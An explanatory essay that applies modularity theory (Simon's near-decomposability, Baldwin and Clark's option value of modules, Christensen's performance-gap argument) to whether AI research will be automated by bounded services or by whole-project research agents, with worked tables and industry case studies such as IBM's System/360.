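# Modular and interdependent architectures as a guide to the automation of AI research

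## Modular and interdependent designs, and two ways to automate AI research

To build better AI systems, researchers choose a question, prepare data, write the code that trains a model, run experiments and interpret the results. AI systems began to automate narrow parts of this work years ago. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) cites programs that searched for better network designs and training settings. It is less clear whether the rest will be automated by many bounded services, each of which does one job and passes the result on through an agreed interface, or by agents that carry out whole projects, from the question to the conclusion.

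Whether AI research is automated by separate services or by a single agent matters for safety because it affects what people can inspect and who holds the capability. When services hand work to one another in an agreed form, an overseer can read what passes between them and test each one separately, even if nobody understands how any of them works inside. A single agent that does everything makes most of the intermediate choices internally. A company with such an agent holds the whole capability, whereas separately sold services could spread it across many firms and buyers, some of whom, Drexler acknowledges, may want to do harm.

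For decades, designers of computers, cars and phones have faced a similar choice between building a product from separable parts and designing it as a whole. Most of the useful vocabulary comes from them and from an older idea about complex systems.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes an imaginary building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin, poorly insulating partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ from each other. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

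A table of numbers can describe how heat flows through the building. Let r(i, j) be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The rate is zero if the cubicles share no wall, large if they share a partition inside one room, and small if a room wall separates them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large numbers all fall into square blocks along the table's diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below a small limit, ε. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Its subsystems behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, since the analyst chooses how small ε has to be.

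Simon also used a parable to explain why anyone would build this way. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and makes the watch from ten of the larger ones. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus completes about 44 of every million watches he starts (0.99 to the power 1,000), whereas Hora completes about nine in ten of his sub-assemblies (0.99 to the power 10). Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he loses about five parts' worth of work at each interruption, while Tempus loses about a hundred. Tempus therefore takes roughly 4,000 times as long to finish a watch.

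That number depends on the assumption that an unfinished assembly falls apart completely, and Simon did not want biologists to take it literally. Hora works alone in the parable. His advantage comes from stable intermediate stages, and he would have it whether or not he shared the work.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature. He cautioned that any complex systems without this structure might largely escape our understanding, because following them would take more memory and calculation than people can manage. An AI research process in which everything affected everything else would be hard to oversee for the same reason.

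### Modules, interfaces and design rules

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark (2000) applied this way of thinking to products in *Design Rules, Volume 1*, using the computer industry as their case. They define a module as a unit whose elements are strongly connected to each other and relatively weakly connected to elements of other units. This definition, which *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) quotes, is close to Simon's room. In practice, designers can replace a module without redesigning the rest of the system.

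An interface is the place where two parts fit together. According to *Modularity Theory*, a page from the Christensen Institute, the think tank that continues the work of the management scholar Clayton Christensen, an architecture is interdependent at an interface if nobody can create one part independently of the other, so the same people have to develop both together. A modular interface has to meet three conditions. The people on either side must know which attributes of a part matter to the system (specifiability) and be able to measure them (verifiability), and the parts must not interact across it in unforeseen ways (predictability). The institute's *What is Modularity Theory?* (2025) uses phones as its example. Any company that meets the specifications can supply parts for an Android phone, whereas one team develops the mutually dependent parts of an iPhone.

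Design rules are the fixed decisions about structure, interfaces and tests that every module must conform to. On The Innovation Show, a business podcast, Baldwin described a design rule as an explicit constraint that lets people who had no part in the original design make something compatible with it. The standard for plugs and sockets is an everyday example.

Dividing a design into parts does not guarantee that the parts are modules. Ethiraj and Levinthal recount the development of Intel's Itanium chip, on which as many as 500 engineers and programmers worked at a time. The architects divided the chip's functions into modules and gave them to separate groups, which hid the dependencies between the modules but did not remove them. When the team first fitted the modules together, in mid-1996, the chip was too big to manufacture economically. Later, when engineers made slight changes to speed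 up slow signals, they disrupted the timing elsewhere and forced other groups to rework their modules.

Ethiraj and Levinthal also simulated designers who misjudge a system's structure. Designers who divided the system too coarsely improved it slowly and tended to settle on an inferior design. Those who divided it too finely did worse, because each group's changes kept disrupting the others' work, and in the extreme case the system stopped improving. The simulation is abstract, but it suggests that dividing a system wrongly can be worse than not dividing it.

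### A toy research project

The design structure matrix, which Donald Steward devised, is a simple tool engineers use to find where the boundaries might go. Each task has a row and a column with the same label, and a mark means that the task in that row needs information from the task in that column. *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* (Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues, 1993) distinguishes three ways two tasks can be related. If only one needs the other's output, people do them in series. If neither does, people can do them in parallel. If each needs the other's output, the tasks are coupled, and the people responsible have to go back and forth until their answers agree.

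Take an AI research project with five tasks, and suppose that each depends on all the others:

| This task needs information from: | Question | Data | Code | Experiments | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | – | X | X | X | X |
| Prepare data | X | – | X | X | X |
| Write training code | X | X | – | X | X |
| Run experiments | X | X | X | – | X |
| Interpret results | X | X | X | X | – |

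All 20 marks are plausible. Researchers choose questions partly by what data they can get. When a result looks odd, they clean the data again or add a measurement to the code. Whoever interprets the results needs to know the code well, since a bug can look like a discovery. In this form the project is a single block, and one person, one close team or one agent would have to keep track of all of it.

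Now suppose the team fixes two interfaces before it starts. One is a task package, which contains the data in an agreed format and defines the score that will be used to answer the question. The other is a results file, which lists every run's question, settings and score in a standard layout. In the next table, X marks a direct dependency and O marks information that passes through one of the two interfaces.

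| This task needs information from: | Question | Data | Code | Experiments | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | – | X | | | |
| Prepare data | X | – | | | |
| Write training code | | O | – | X | |
| Run experiments | | O | X | – | |
| Interpret results | | | | O | – |

Seven marks remain, and the project has become three modules: question and data, code and experiments, and interpretation. The team can now replace whatever writes the code and runs the experiments without changing anything else, as long as the replacement reads the same package and produces the same file. Several competing versions can work from one package at the same time. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) lists these gains as the purposes of modularity: it makes complexity manageable, lets people work in parallel, and accommodates future uncertainty.

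Some of the other 13 marks, now gone from the table, stood for information that somebody needed. A person who sees a strange score can no longer find out how the code treated damaged records unless the results file has a field for it. Eppinger and colleagues call a dependence weak if the missing information will fall within predictable limits, because people can then start from a good guess, and strong if the information is both important and hard to predict. The two interfaces are safe to the extent that they replace weak dependencies. If they replace strong ones, the project will run into the same trouble as the Itanium team.

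### AI services and research agents

Drexler's report, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the main statement of the view that advanced AI will consist of services. The definition most readers use comes from *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the debate took place. An AI service is a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources and in bounded time. Drexler's standard example is translation. A translation system might draw on enormous knowledge of history or chemistry, but its job would still end with the translated text. "Comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) means a set of services wide enough to cover nearly any task, including developing new services.

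Drexler and his readers contrast a system of services with an agent that has artificial general intelligence (AGI), pursues open-ended goals without a time limit, and improves itself. For research, the most important difference is where development happens. In a system of services, design, training and testing are separate components that people can see, whereas in the classic picture an AGI agent is a single opaque system that does all this work on itself.

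In the context of automating AI research, a research agent is one AI system that carries a project through many stages and chooses its own intermediate steps. It need not have open-ended goals or modify itself. An agent with one question, one week and a fixed computing budget fits the definition of a service when seen from outside. It differs from a narrower service in how much it decides between handovers.

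Services and research agents are therefore the ends of a range. A program that only tunes training settings is near one end, an agent that takes on the whole toy project is near the other, and an agent that handles only the middle module (code and experiments) is in between. Drexler allows for all of these. He expects services to call on narrower services, in an architecture "neither atomized nor monolithic", and says that services can provide stable, task-focused agents. He also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents.

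Baldwin goes further and calls AI agents modules, according to The Innovation Show. She argues that to use them well, companies have to map the tasks and transfers in their own workflows. Describing agents as modules holds where somebody has fixed the agent's inputs and outputs. An agent that can carry out a whole project as it chooses may be a module to the company using it, but the work within the project can be as interdependent as in the first table.

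### The system, the process and the industry

"Modular" can describe an AI system, a research process or an industry, and one can be modular when the others are not. An AI system is modular if engineers can change one part without changing the rest. They can often swap the model but keep the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. But the network inside the model may not divide up in any useful way. A research process is modular if its stages connect only through fixed interfaces, as in the second table. An industry is modular if different firms make the parts and sell them to each other.

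A single company could run the second version of the toy project in-house and still use a modular process. It could even use the same model for all three modules, in separate sessions, with only the task package and the results file passing between them. Conversely, two firms whose engineers talk every day can design closely interdependent parts together. Boundaries between organisations tend to follow boundaries between technical modules, a pattern known as mirroring, but they don't always. The fact that customers buy a complete research agent from one firm doesn't prove that the work inside the agent is undivided.

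According to The Open Group's *Product Architecture*, Christensen held that interdependent designs get the most functionality and reliability out of a product. He held that they win while products fall short of what customers need, and that modular designs win afterwards. *Disruption, disintegration and the dissipation of differentiability* (Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman, 2002) makes the parallel claim that companies that do everything in-house have their greatest advantage where products fall short of what customers need, and tend to be at a disadvantage where products offer more than customers need.

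Baldwin and Clark start from the design of the product. They attribute the computer industry's extraordinary growth to building complex machines from smaller parts that people could design independently. In their account, this is valuable because designers are free to try new versions of each part and keep only the better ones.

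## Baldwin and Clark: why freedom to replace parts separately has value

A financial option is the right, without the obligation, to buy or sell something at an agreed price. Its holder uses it if the price moves favorably and otherwise lets it lapse. Designers are in a similar position. Lenfle and Baldwin (2007) point out in *From Manufacturing to Design* that nobody has to accept a new version of a part, because the old one still works. They add that splitting a design into modules creates at least as many of these options as there are modules.

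### Many small options or one large one

The mathematical core of the theory comes from the economist Robert Merton, who proved in 1973 that a portfolio of options is worth at least as much as an option on a portfolio. Suppose one investor holds separate options on shares A and B, while another holds a single option on the pair. If A gains $10 and B loses $10, the first investor uses only the option on A and makes $10. The second has to take both shares or neither, and makes nothing. If a and b are the gains on the two shares, max(a, 0) + max(b, 0) is never less than max(a + b, 0), because the first investor can always make the same choice as the second.

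Baldwin (2017), in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, applies this to a computer with four components: a drive system, a main board, a screen and packaging. Designers try to improve all four, and each new design has an even chance of being worth $20 more or $20 less than the old one. In an integral system, the company must take all the new designs or none because the components depend on each other, while in a modular system it can choose component by component.

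In Baldwin's example, the new drive system and screen are better than the old ones, but the new main board and packaging are worse. The integral system gains nothing because the good and bad results cancel. The modular system gains $40 because it can adopt the two better parts and keep the old main board and packaging.

That is only one of 16 equally likely outcomes. The full set looks like this:

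| Components that improve | Chance | Gain, integral | Gain, modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/16 | $80 | $80 |
| 3 | 4/16 | $40 | $60 |
| 2 | 6/16 | $0 | $40 |
| 1 | 4/16 | $0 (redesign rejected) | $20 |
| 0 | 1/16 | $0 (redesign rejected) | $0 |
| Expected gain | | $15 | $40 |

The designers have the same skill and luck in both cases, so the whole $25 difference comes from being able to separate good results from bad ones. The comparison slightly favors the integral system, because it assumes the company can throw away a redesign that fails as a whole. A company that had to accept whatever its designers produced would gain nothing on average.

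The modular design has an advantage only if the components vary at least partly independently. If all four always improved or worsened together, only the top and bottom rows of the table could occur, and the modular and integral designs would both have an expected gain of $40.

Because the company can reject failures, it has reason to welcome variation. Baldwin proves that widening the spread of a part's possible results, without changing their average, never lowers the value of the option and may raise it. If each component gained or lost $40 instead of $20, the modular system's expected gain would double to $80. Managers can therefore encourage risky attempts at a part they are free to reject. This does not apply to a production process where every step is essential and one bad result holds up the rest.

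### The value of a single module

The four-component example leaves out what it costs to try a new design, and it allows only one attempt at each part. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, name three things that determine what a module's options are worth: how widely the results of redesigning it may vary, what each independent attempt costs, and how visible the module is to the rest of the system. The formula for a module's net option value combines them:

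V = max over k of [ σ × √n × Q(k) − C(n) × k − Z ]

- k is the number of versions that designers try in parallel. "Max over k" means that they choose the number that makes V largest.
- σ (sigma) is the module's technical potential, or how widely the results of redesigning it may vary per unit of size.
- n is the module's size, for instance the number of design decisions it contains. If these vary independently, their variances add up, so the spread of the module's results grows with the square root of n.
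- Q(k) is the expected value of the best of k random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), or zero if all the draws are negative. The zero is there because designers can keep the old version.
- C(n) is the cost of one trial of a module of that size.
- Z is the cost of changing the other modules that "see" this one, meaning those whose own designs rely on it.

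Q(k) rises quickly at first and then slowly. Take a module for which σ√n is $100 and Z is zero, and compare trials that cost $25 each with trials that cost $5:

| Versions tried (k) | Q(k) | Net value at $25 a trial | Net value at $5 a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | $15 | $35 |
| 2 | 0.68 | $18 | $58 |
| 3 | 0.89 | $14 | $74 |
| 5 | 1.17 | −$8 | $92 |
| 10 | 1.54 | −$96 | $104 |
| 25 | 1.97 | −$429 | $72 |

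At $25 a trial, the company should try two versions, for an expected net gain of $18. At $5 a trial, it should try ten, for an expected net gain of $104. Doubling sigma to $200 while trials still cost $25 has a similar effect, raising the best number of trials from two to four and the expected net gain from $18 to $109. Parallel experiments are therefore most worthwhile where results are hard to predict and tests are cheap.

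Z can cancel the value of redesigning a module. The standard for plugs and sockets may well have room for improvement, but a better plug would force every appliance maker to change its products. Designers of a hidden module do not face this cost, because no other module depends on its details. In the table's example, a Z of $50 would make the module not worth redesigning at $25 a trial, and would halve the value of redesigning it at $5 a trial.

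Clark and Baldwin value a whole system by adding up the net option values of its modules and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture. That cost probably grows with the number of modules. In *Valuing modularity as a real option*, Gamba and Fusari (2009) build this into their version of the model, reasoning that more modules need more design rules and interfaces.

### Splitting a design into equal modules

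Suppose designers make one attempt to improve a design of size N that is a single block. Before costs, the attempt is worth σ × √N × Q(1). If they instead divide the design into M equal modules and make one attempt at each, each attempt is worth σ × √(N/M) × Q(1). Together, the M attempts are worth M/√M, or √M, times as much as the one attempt at the block. Four modules double the value, and 25 modules multiply it by five.

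In Baldwin's four-component example, the ratio was 40 to 15, which is more than two, because each component can only gain or lose exactly $20. If the components' results followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the expected gains would be about $32 and $16, a ratio of two.

Splitting a system into modules also makes more trials worthwhile. If the cost of a trial is proportional to the size of the module, a module one twenty-fifth the size of the system costs one twenty-fifth as much to try, but the spread of its results is still one fifth as large. Each dollar spent on trials therefore buys more variation, and the best number of trials goes up.

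### Where sigma would come from

Options traders mostly estimate volatility from a share's past price movements, but designs rarely have a comparable record. In a 2023 retrospective on *Design Rules*, Baldwin recalls that practitioners who tried to use the method most often asked where to get sigma, the measure of volatility. She had no answer, because estimating it would have required large groups of past designs similar enough to form a meaningful distribution, and even defining such groups seemed impossible. She avoided the problem for 15 years, hoping for a quick fix, but none appeared.

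Gamba and Fusari suggest two ways to estimate sigma, the volatility of a design's value. A company can simulate that value from forecasts of the revenues and costs that drive it, or it can use the share price of a listed firm that faces the same risks. Their model also drops the assumption that results follow a bell curve. These methods could work for one of their examples, a bank that is reorganising its divisions. But nobody can reliably forecast the revenues and costs of a new technology, and a comparable listed firm may not exist.

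Baldwin now believes that nobody can reliably estimate such distributions for many technologies, so her second volume keeps to propositions that hold for any distribution with finite limits. Merton's result is one of them, because it holds for every possible outcome. Designers can therefore be sure that separate options are worth at least as much as one combined option with the same underlying results. But without an estimate of sigma, they can't tell how much more the separate options are worth, or whether the difference would cover the cost of the design rules, interfaces and tests that modularity requires. The square-root rule and every dollar figure in the tables above depend on numbers that can't be derived from the theory.

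The formula also treats the decision as made at a single moment, whereas in practice a company has the option to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can either deploy an AI system now or run a pilot first. In its numerical results, moderate expected progress in AI lowers the modularity needed to justify deploying immediately, because a modular deployment can take in later upgrades. Very rapid expected progress raises it again, because a pilot gives the firm access to the larger gains without tying it to today's architecture. This pattern depends on the numbers chosen and may not hold in general, but it shows that a high sigma can be a reason to delay building as well as to build in modules.

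### IBM's System/360

The evidence that persuaded Baldwin and Clark came from IBM, which dominated the computer industry in the 1960s. According to Lenfle and Baldwin, the first computers had extremely integral designs, and engineers had to learn much about how the parts affected one another before they could consider separating them. By 1961 IBM had several product lines, and customers who moved to a better machine had to pay to have their programs rewritten. IBM decided to replace these lines with a single family, System/360, which it designed between 1961 and 1966.

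All the processors in the family were binary-compatible, meaning a program written for one would run on the others unchanged. IBM also standardised the connections between processors and other equipment. To do this, it had to divide development into three stages: architects fixed the design rules, separate teams then worked on their own modules, and engineers integrated and tested the whole. IBM came close to failure at several points during the change, and Lenfle and Baldwin credit a few managers and engineers with rescuing the project.

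IBM meant the modular design to serve its own customers, but other firms soon used it. Many engineers who knew the design rules left to join companies that made "plug-compatible" devices, which customers could attach to a System/360 computer without IBM's permission. These companies didn't need to understand the inside of IBM's modules, because they connected their products at the points IBM had designed for its own equipment. The interfaces were too simple to patent, so IBM could only sue afterwards. Courts eventually decided most of the questions in its favour, but by then the newcomers were well established and customers expected open interfaces.

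Baldwin reports that 12 new sub-industries appeared between 1965 and 1975. By 1980 more than 200 new firms had entered the computer industry, and 80% of them made modules rather than whole systems. That year the combined market value of these new firms and the other independent firms in the new cluster overtook IBM's.

In a thought experiment based on System/360, Baldwin and Clark calculated that a modular system could be worth 25 or more times as much as a comparable integral one. According to Lenfle and Baldwin, the calculation assumes a change from one module to 25, roughly the change that System/360 made to IBM's earlier designs. Baldwin concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the integral system would have no chance in direct competition.

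The square-root rule gives a factor of only five for 25 modules, so most of the rest has to come from additional trials. In the earlier example, an integral system with a spread of $100 and trials at $25 is worth $18 after two trials. If it is split into 25 equal modules, each has a spread of $20 and costs $1 to try. The best plan is then to run ten trials of each module, which makes each worth about $21 and the whole system worth $519, or 29 times as much. The company could spend about $500 on design rules, interfaces and tests before the integral design became the better choice.

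Cheaper trials raise the dollar value of a modular design but lower the ratio of its value to that of an integral one. If a trial of the whole system cost $5 instead of $25, the integral system would be worth $104 and the modular one about $880, which is between eight and nine times as much. As the cost of a trial approaches zero, the ratio falls towards five, because designers can then afford to try many versions of the whole system as well.

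In her retrospective, Baldwin accepts the criticism that she and Clark inferred cause from the order of events, and did so from a single case. The computer industry broke up after System/360, but that alone doesn't prove that System/360 caused the breakup. Lenfle and Baldwin also note that a monopoly can make modular products.

Studies of software provide some support from outside the hardware industry. Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001), in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, applied the option model to KWIC, a small indexing program that the computer scientist David Parnas had used to compare ways of dividing up software. Their valuations agreed with Parnas's conclusions. This agreement shows that the theory is consistent with expert judgment, but it is less a test of the theory's predictions. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, in *The Impact of Component Modularity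 on Design Evolution*, studied how real software changed over time and found that tightly coupled components were harder to maintain and augment. The theory would predict this, although the finding concerns how easy software is to change and doesn't estimate the value of that ease.

### Changes that only pay together

Baldwin and Clark hoped that designers would use their theory to plan changes step by step. They described six basic moves, which they called modular operators: splitting a design into modules, substituting one module for another, adding a module, leaving one out, turning a function that several modules share into a module of its own, and making a module work in more than one system. They gave each move its own option formula.

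People hardly ever used the formulas. Baldwin now thinks that people plan groups of changes to complex systems, and with good reason. Some changes are complements, meaning each is worth more if the other happens too. In the extreme case, one is worthless without the other, so neither has a value of its own that a formula could measure.

In the four-component computer, a new screen might be worth −$20 with the old main board, and a new main board −$20 with the old screen, while the two new parts together are worth $60. Teams that test one part at a time will reject both and miss the improvement, which a single team could find by designing the screen and the board together. This doesn't contradict Merton's inequality, because the inequality applies to parts whose values add up, and the values of these parts don't.

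Lenfle and Baldwin summarise research by Sebastian Fixson and Jin-Kyu Park on the bicycle drive train, the set of parts that carries power from the pedals to the wheel. When five of its six components were aligned precisely, riders could change gear without taking a hand off the handlebars. Almost all customers soon wanted this, and rivals found the alignment hard to copy. Within five years, an industry of many specialised firms had become highly concentrated. The market share of Shimano, which introduced the new system, rose from about 15% to 57% for road bikes and from 45% to 78% for mountain bikes. The older modular design had let firms improve each part separately, but the most valuable improvement required changing five parts at once.

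This is a more serious problem for the theory than the missing sigma, which better data could in principle help estimate. If the largest gains come from changing modules in combination, the sum of the modules' separate values omits those gains, however accurately each value is measured.

### Dependencies that nobody has mapped

Designers can avoid separating strong complements if they know where the dependencies are. The design structure matrix is supposed to show them, but Baldwin's retrospective describes how hard it is to fill in for a real system. Someone has to list every task and ask each participant whose information or actions they rely on. Participants often know about dependencies without realizing it. The survey is expensive and distracts people from their work, so most companies let their systems grow and wait for hidden dependencies to appear as bugs, errors and delays.

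Even with unlimited money, people can trace the dependencies between a system's parts only once it has a detailed design or a working prototype. IBM's architects could learn from a generation of earlier computers, but the inventors of an entirely new product have no such record. If they fix the boundaries between parts too early, they may unknowingly separate parts that depend on each other.

Baldwin mentions one partial remedy. Engineers who design chips with specialised software work in an environment that reveals dependencies and limits where new ones can arise. AI research is partly like this, because so much of it takes place in code. A program can log which files each stage reads and writes, but not how a researcher's memory of last month's failed run affects the choice of the next one.

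### Measuring a module of AI research

Baldwin and Clark, in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, set out when their method applies. The process must be costly, and its results must be uncertain beforehand. People must be able to rank the results afterwards and decide only then whether to use them. Many people must also be able to use the output without using it up. If better results are also worth more money, the process contains options whose value depends on Q(k).

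In AI research, data filters and optimisers fit these conditions well. A data filter is a program that selects the documents a model learns from. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers during training. In the toy project described earlier, the filter would belong to the module for question and data, and the optimiser to the module for code and experiments. Nobody can be sure in advance which new version will help, but a team can train a model with each, compare the scores and keep the old version if nothing beats it. The winning version is code, so the team can copy it freely.

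Most of the formula's inputs then correspond to something a research team could record:

| Input | Data filter | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| k, number of versions tried | Filters tested against the same training code | Optimisers tested on the same data |
| C(n), cost of a trial | Computing and staff time to filter the data, train a test model and score it | Computing and staff time to tune the settings, train a test model and score it |
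| σ√n, spread of results | Standard deviation of the change in score across filters | Standard deviation of the change in computing needed to reach a fixed score |
| Z, cost to other modules | Adjusting training settings to suit the new data | Adjusting batch sizes, memory use or the model's design |

The cost of a trial is the easiest to measure, since companies already track their computing bills. The module's size, n, is the hardest, because there is no natural way to count the design decisions in a filter. But n affects the spread only through the product σ√n, so a team that measures the spread of the whole module's results doesn't need to know σ and n separately. It would need n only to predict the effect of splitting the module further.

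Sigma is easier to estimate in AI research than for the products Baldwin had in mind. A team that tests 50 filters on the same data, with the same training code and the same score, has the kind of comparable group that she thought nobody could assemble. But designers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the spread among early versions may be a poor guide to the spread among later ones. Teams also usually run trials on small models to save money, and a filter that helps a small model may not help a large one. They can check this by running a few versions at both sizes.

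Random variation is another problem, because two training runs with identical settings can end with different scores. If this noise has the same standard deviation as the real differences between filters, the measured spread will be about 1.4 times the true one. A team that picks the best-scoring version will then get, on average, only half the improvement it measured, because it has partly selected for luck. Repeating the runs reduces the error, but each trial then takes more compute.

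Improvements to the optimiser are easier to price than improvements to the filter. If a new optimiser reaches the same score with 10% less computing, a team can calculate the saving directly from its computing bill. A better filter may raise a score that has no market price. The team can price that gain as the cost of the extra computing that would have raised the score by the same amount, but only if more computing could have done so.

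Measuring Z and the complements between modules requires a different kind of experiment. A team can train four models: one with the old filter and old optimiser, one with only the filter changed, one with only the optimiser changed, and one with both changed. If each change alone adds one point and both together add two, their values are separate and the formula applies. If both together add five, most of the gain comes from the combination, and teams that work on the two modules separately may never find it. Ten modules form 45 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss gains that need three or more changes at once.

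It is much harder to know what to measure when choosing a research question. A team can compare two filters on the same score, but two questions usually lead to different experiments with different measures of success, and it may take years to find out which was the better choice. Without an agreed ranking, a team can't observe the spread of results or pick the best of k attempts, however few resources each attempt takes.

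## Christensen: integrated products while performance falls short, modular ones afterwards

In Baldwin and Clark's formulas, a better part has value because designers are free to adopt it, but the formulas have no separate term for how well the product already serves its customers. Christensen argues that this decides whether integrated or modular designs win. He developed the argument in a 2002 paper with Verlinden and Westerman, and in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), a book for managers written with Michael Raynor.

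Christensen's argument starts from the performance gap, which is how far a product falls short of what a given group of customers needs. While there is a gap, customers choose the product that performs best, and he expects that product to have an interdependent design. Once the gap has closed, they choose for other reasons, and modular designs gain an advantage.

### What standard interfaces cost

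Engineers who design to a standard interface give up choices. If the standard fixes a signal's timing or a connector's layout, they can't change it to make a particular pair of parts work better together. In a book passage reproduced in Stratechery's *AI Integration and Modularization*, Christensen and Raynor argue that this loss of freedom forces engineers to settle for less performance than the available technology allows. A company that does this falls behind while customers still want more than any product offers.

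Christensen's example is the early mainframe computer. Its design depended on how the factory would build it, and the factory's methods depended on the design, so an independent firm could not have manufactured mainframes under contract. A company that made any critical part, such as the operating system, core memory or logic circuits, had to make all of them, because engineers had to adjust each part to the others during development.

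That last step goes from products to firms, and the boundaries of the two need not match, as explained earlier. The success of integrated firms is therefore only indirect evidence for interdependent products.

The claim that standard interfaces keep engineers from the best possible design also has some indirect support. According to *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* in MIT Sloan Management Review, modular designs make research and development more predictable but tend to produce incremental improvements, while designs with tightly coupled parts are riskier and more likely to lead to breakthroughs. This doesn't establish when customers stop needing the best design.

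### Products overshoot one group of customers at a time

Christensen explained how products come to exceed what most customers need in a 2004 talk to open-source software companies, which Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014) transcribes. Customers can use only so much improvement. Carmakers offer better engines every year, but drivers still have to obey the speed limit. In the early 1980s, typists had to pause while Intel's 286 chip caught up with them. By 2004, Intel's processors were far faster than most office workers needed, although a few demanding users still wanted more. Companies keep improving their products past the needs of ordinary customers because demanding customers pay higher prices.

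Customers whose product is already fast enough won't pay much for more speed, but they may still want a product that arrives quickly, fits an unusual need or costs less. Modular designs suit these customers well because a company can combine parts from different suppliers and upgrade them separately. Modular designs still perform somewhat worse than integrated ones, but these customers don't need the extra performance.

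Christensen's figures for computer chips illustrate how this could happen. Each year, manufacturers could fit 60% more transistors on a given area of silicon. Circuit designers could use only 20% more, because they lacked the time and money to design more complex circuits. The ratio of available transistors to used ones therefore grew by a third each year (1.6 ÷ 1.2).

Suppose that a modular circuit wastes half its transistors compared with one that engineers have optimised as a whole. Take three groups of customers whose needs all grow by 20% a year from different starting points:

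| Customers | Transistors needed today, relative to supply | Optimised design becomes sufficient | Modular design becomes sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least demanding | Half | 2.4 years ago | Now |
| Mainstream | Equal | Now | In 2.4 years |
| Most demanding | Four times | In 4.8 years | In 7.2 years |

In three years, modular circuits will be good enough for the first two groups, while the third will still want the best optimised circuit it can get. Both kinds of design can therefore do well in the same industry at once. In 2002, Christensen and colleagues likewise concluded that integrated firms will often dominate the most demanding tiers of a large market, and specialised firms the less demanding ones.

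The wait between the last two columns is the same for every group. It equals ln(1/(1 − w)) ÷ ln((1 + g)/(1 + h)), where w is the share of performance that the modular design gives up, g is the yearly growth in supply and h is the yearly growth in needs. With needs growing by 20% a year, the wait is 2.4 years. If needs grew by 50% a year, it would be almost 11 years. If they grew by 60% or more, a modular design that falls short today would never catch up.

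The theory therefore assumes that performance grows faster than customers' needs. Christensen held that it almost always does, and much of the later criticism concerns this assumption.

### Knowing where to put the interface

When a product performs better than customers need, its makers can give up some performance to use a standard interface, but they also have to know what the standard should contain. The interface has to meet the three conditions described earlier: specifiability, verifiability and predictability. Early mainframe makers could not have met these conditions at the boundary between design and manufacturing, even if their customers had wanted little performance.

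Christensen used the history of chemistry to explain how such knowledge develops. DuPont once employed some of the world's best organic chemists, who discovered materials such as nylon by trial and error. As chemists repeated this work, they began to recognise which methods led to which results, and less expert companies could enter the business. Later, quantum theory let people predict a material's properties from its molecular structure. Christensen claimed, with admitted exaggeration, that someone with an ordinary engineering degree and good software could then design better molecules than the earlier experts. He thought that products moved from interdependent to modular in much the same way.

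Modular suppliers can therefore take over only once a product performs well enough for most customers and engineers can predict how its parts affect each other. A product may meet either requirement first. For example, engineers may understand every part while customers still want more than a standard design can deliver. The short version of the theory, in which sufficient performance leads to modularity, leaves out the case where a product performs well enough but engineers still can't predict how its parts affect each other.

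### Where the profits go

Christensen also argued that profits collect wherever performance is still not good enough. In the early years of computing, he said, IBM had 70% of the market and 95% of the industry's profits. In a similar period, General Motors sold 55% of cars and earned 80% of the profits. Their suppliers earned very little, because the quality of a computer or car depended mostly on how the company combined the parts.

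When interfaces are standard, the advantage moves from the companies that assemble products to those that make the parts. A computer maker that installs a faster processor can't stay ahead for long, because its rivals can buy the same processor. It also loses the cost advantage of being large. Designing a proprietary system is a large fixed cost, which big producers can spread over more sales, but a company that assembles bought parts has mostly variable costs, so small rivals can match its prices.

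IBM's personal computer is the standard example. Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden write in *Skate to Where the Money Will Be* that in the early 1980s IBM bought its operating system from Microsoft and its processor from Intel, and that these two suppliers went on to capture most of the industry's profits. IBM kept the design and assembly of the whole machine, which was where it had made its money in mainframes.

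Christensen generalised this into a "law of conservation of modularity", which the book calls the conservation of attractive profits. At any boundary between two layers of a system, one side has to adapt so that engineers can optimise the other. A programmer can't change 25 lines of Windows to make an application run better, because the change might disrupt something else. The application has to adapt instead. Linux, an open-source operating system, is modular, so the programmer can change it to suit the application. Christensen therefore expected companies to make less money from operating systems and more from what they built on top, such as Google's search engine.

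"Law" is too strong a word. When a listener asked whether the profits might disappear, Christensen answered that they would move to other companies, but he supported this only with examples. It can also be hard to tell which layer the profits will move to. Christensen thought that Red Hat, which sells Linux, made its money from software that kept the system running reliably. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who was in the audience, disagreed and thought the value lay in selecting and assembling the components.

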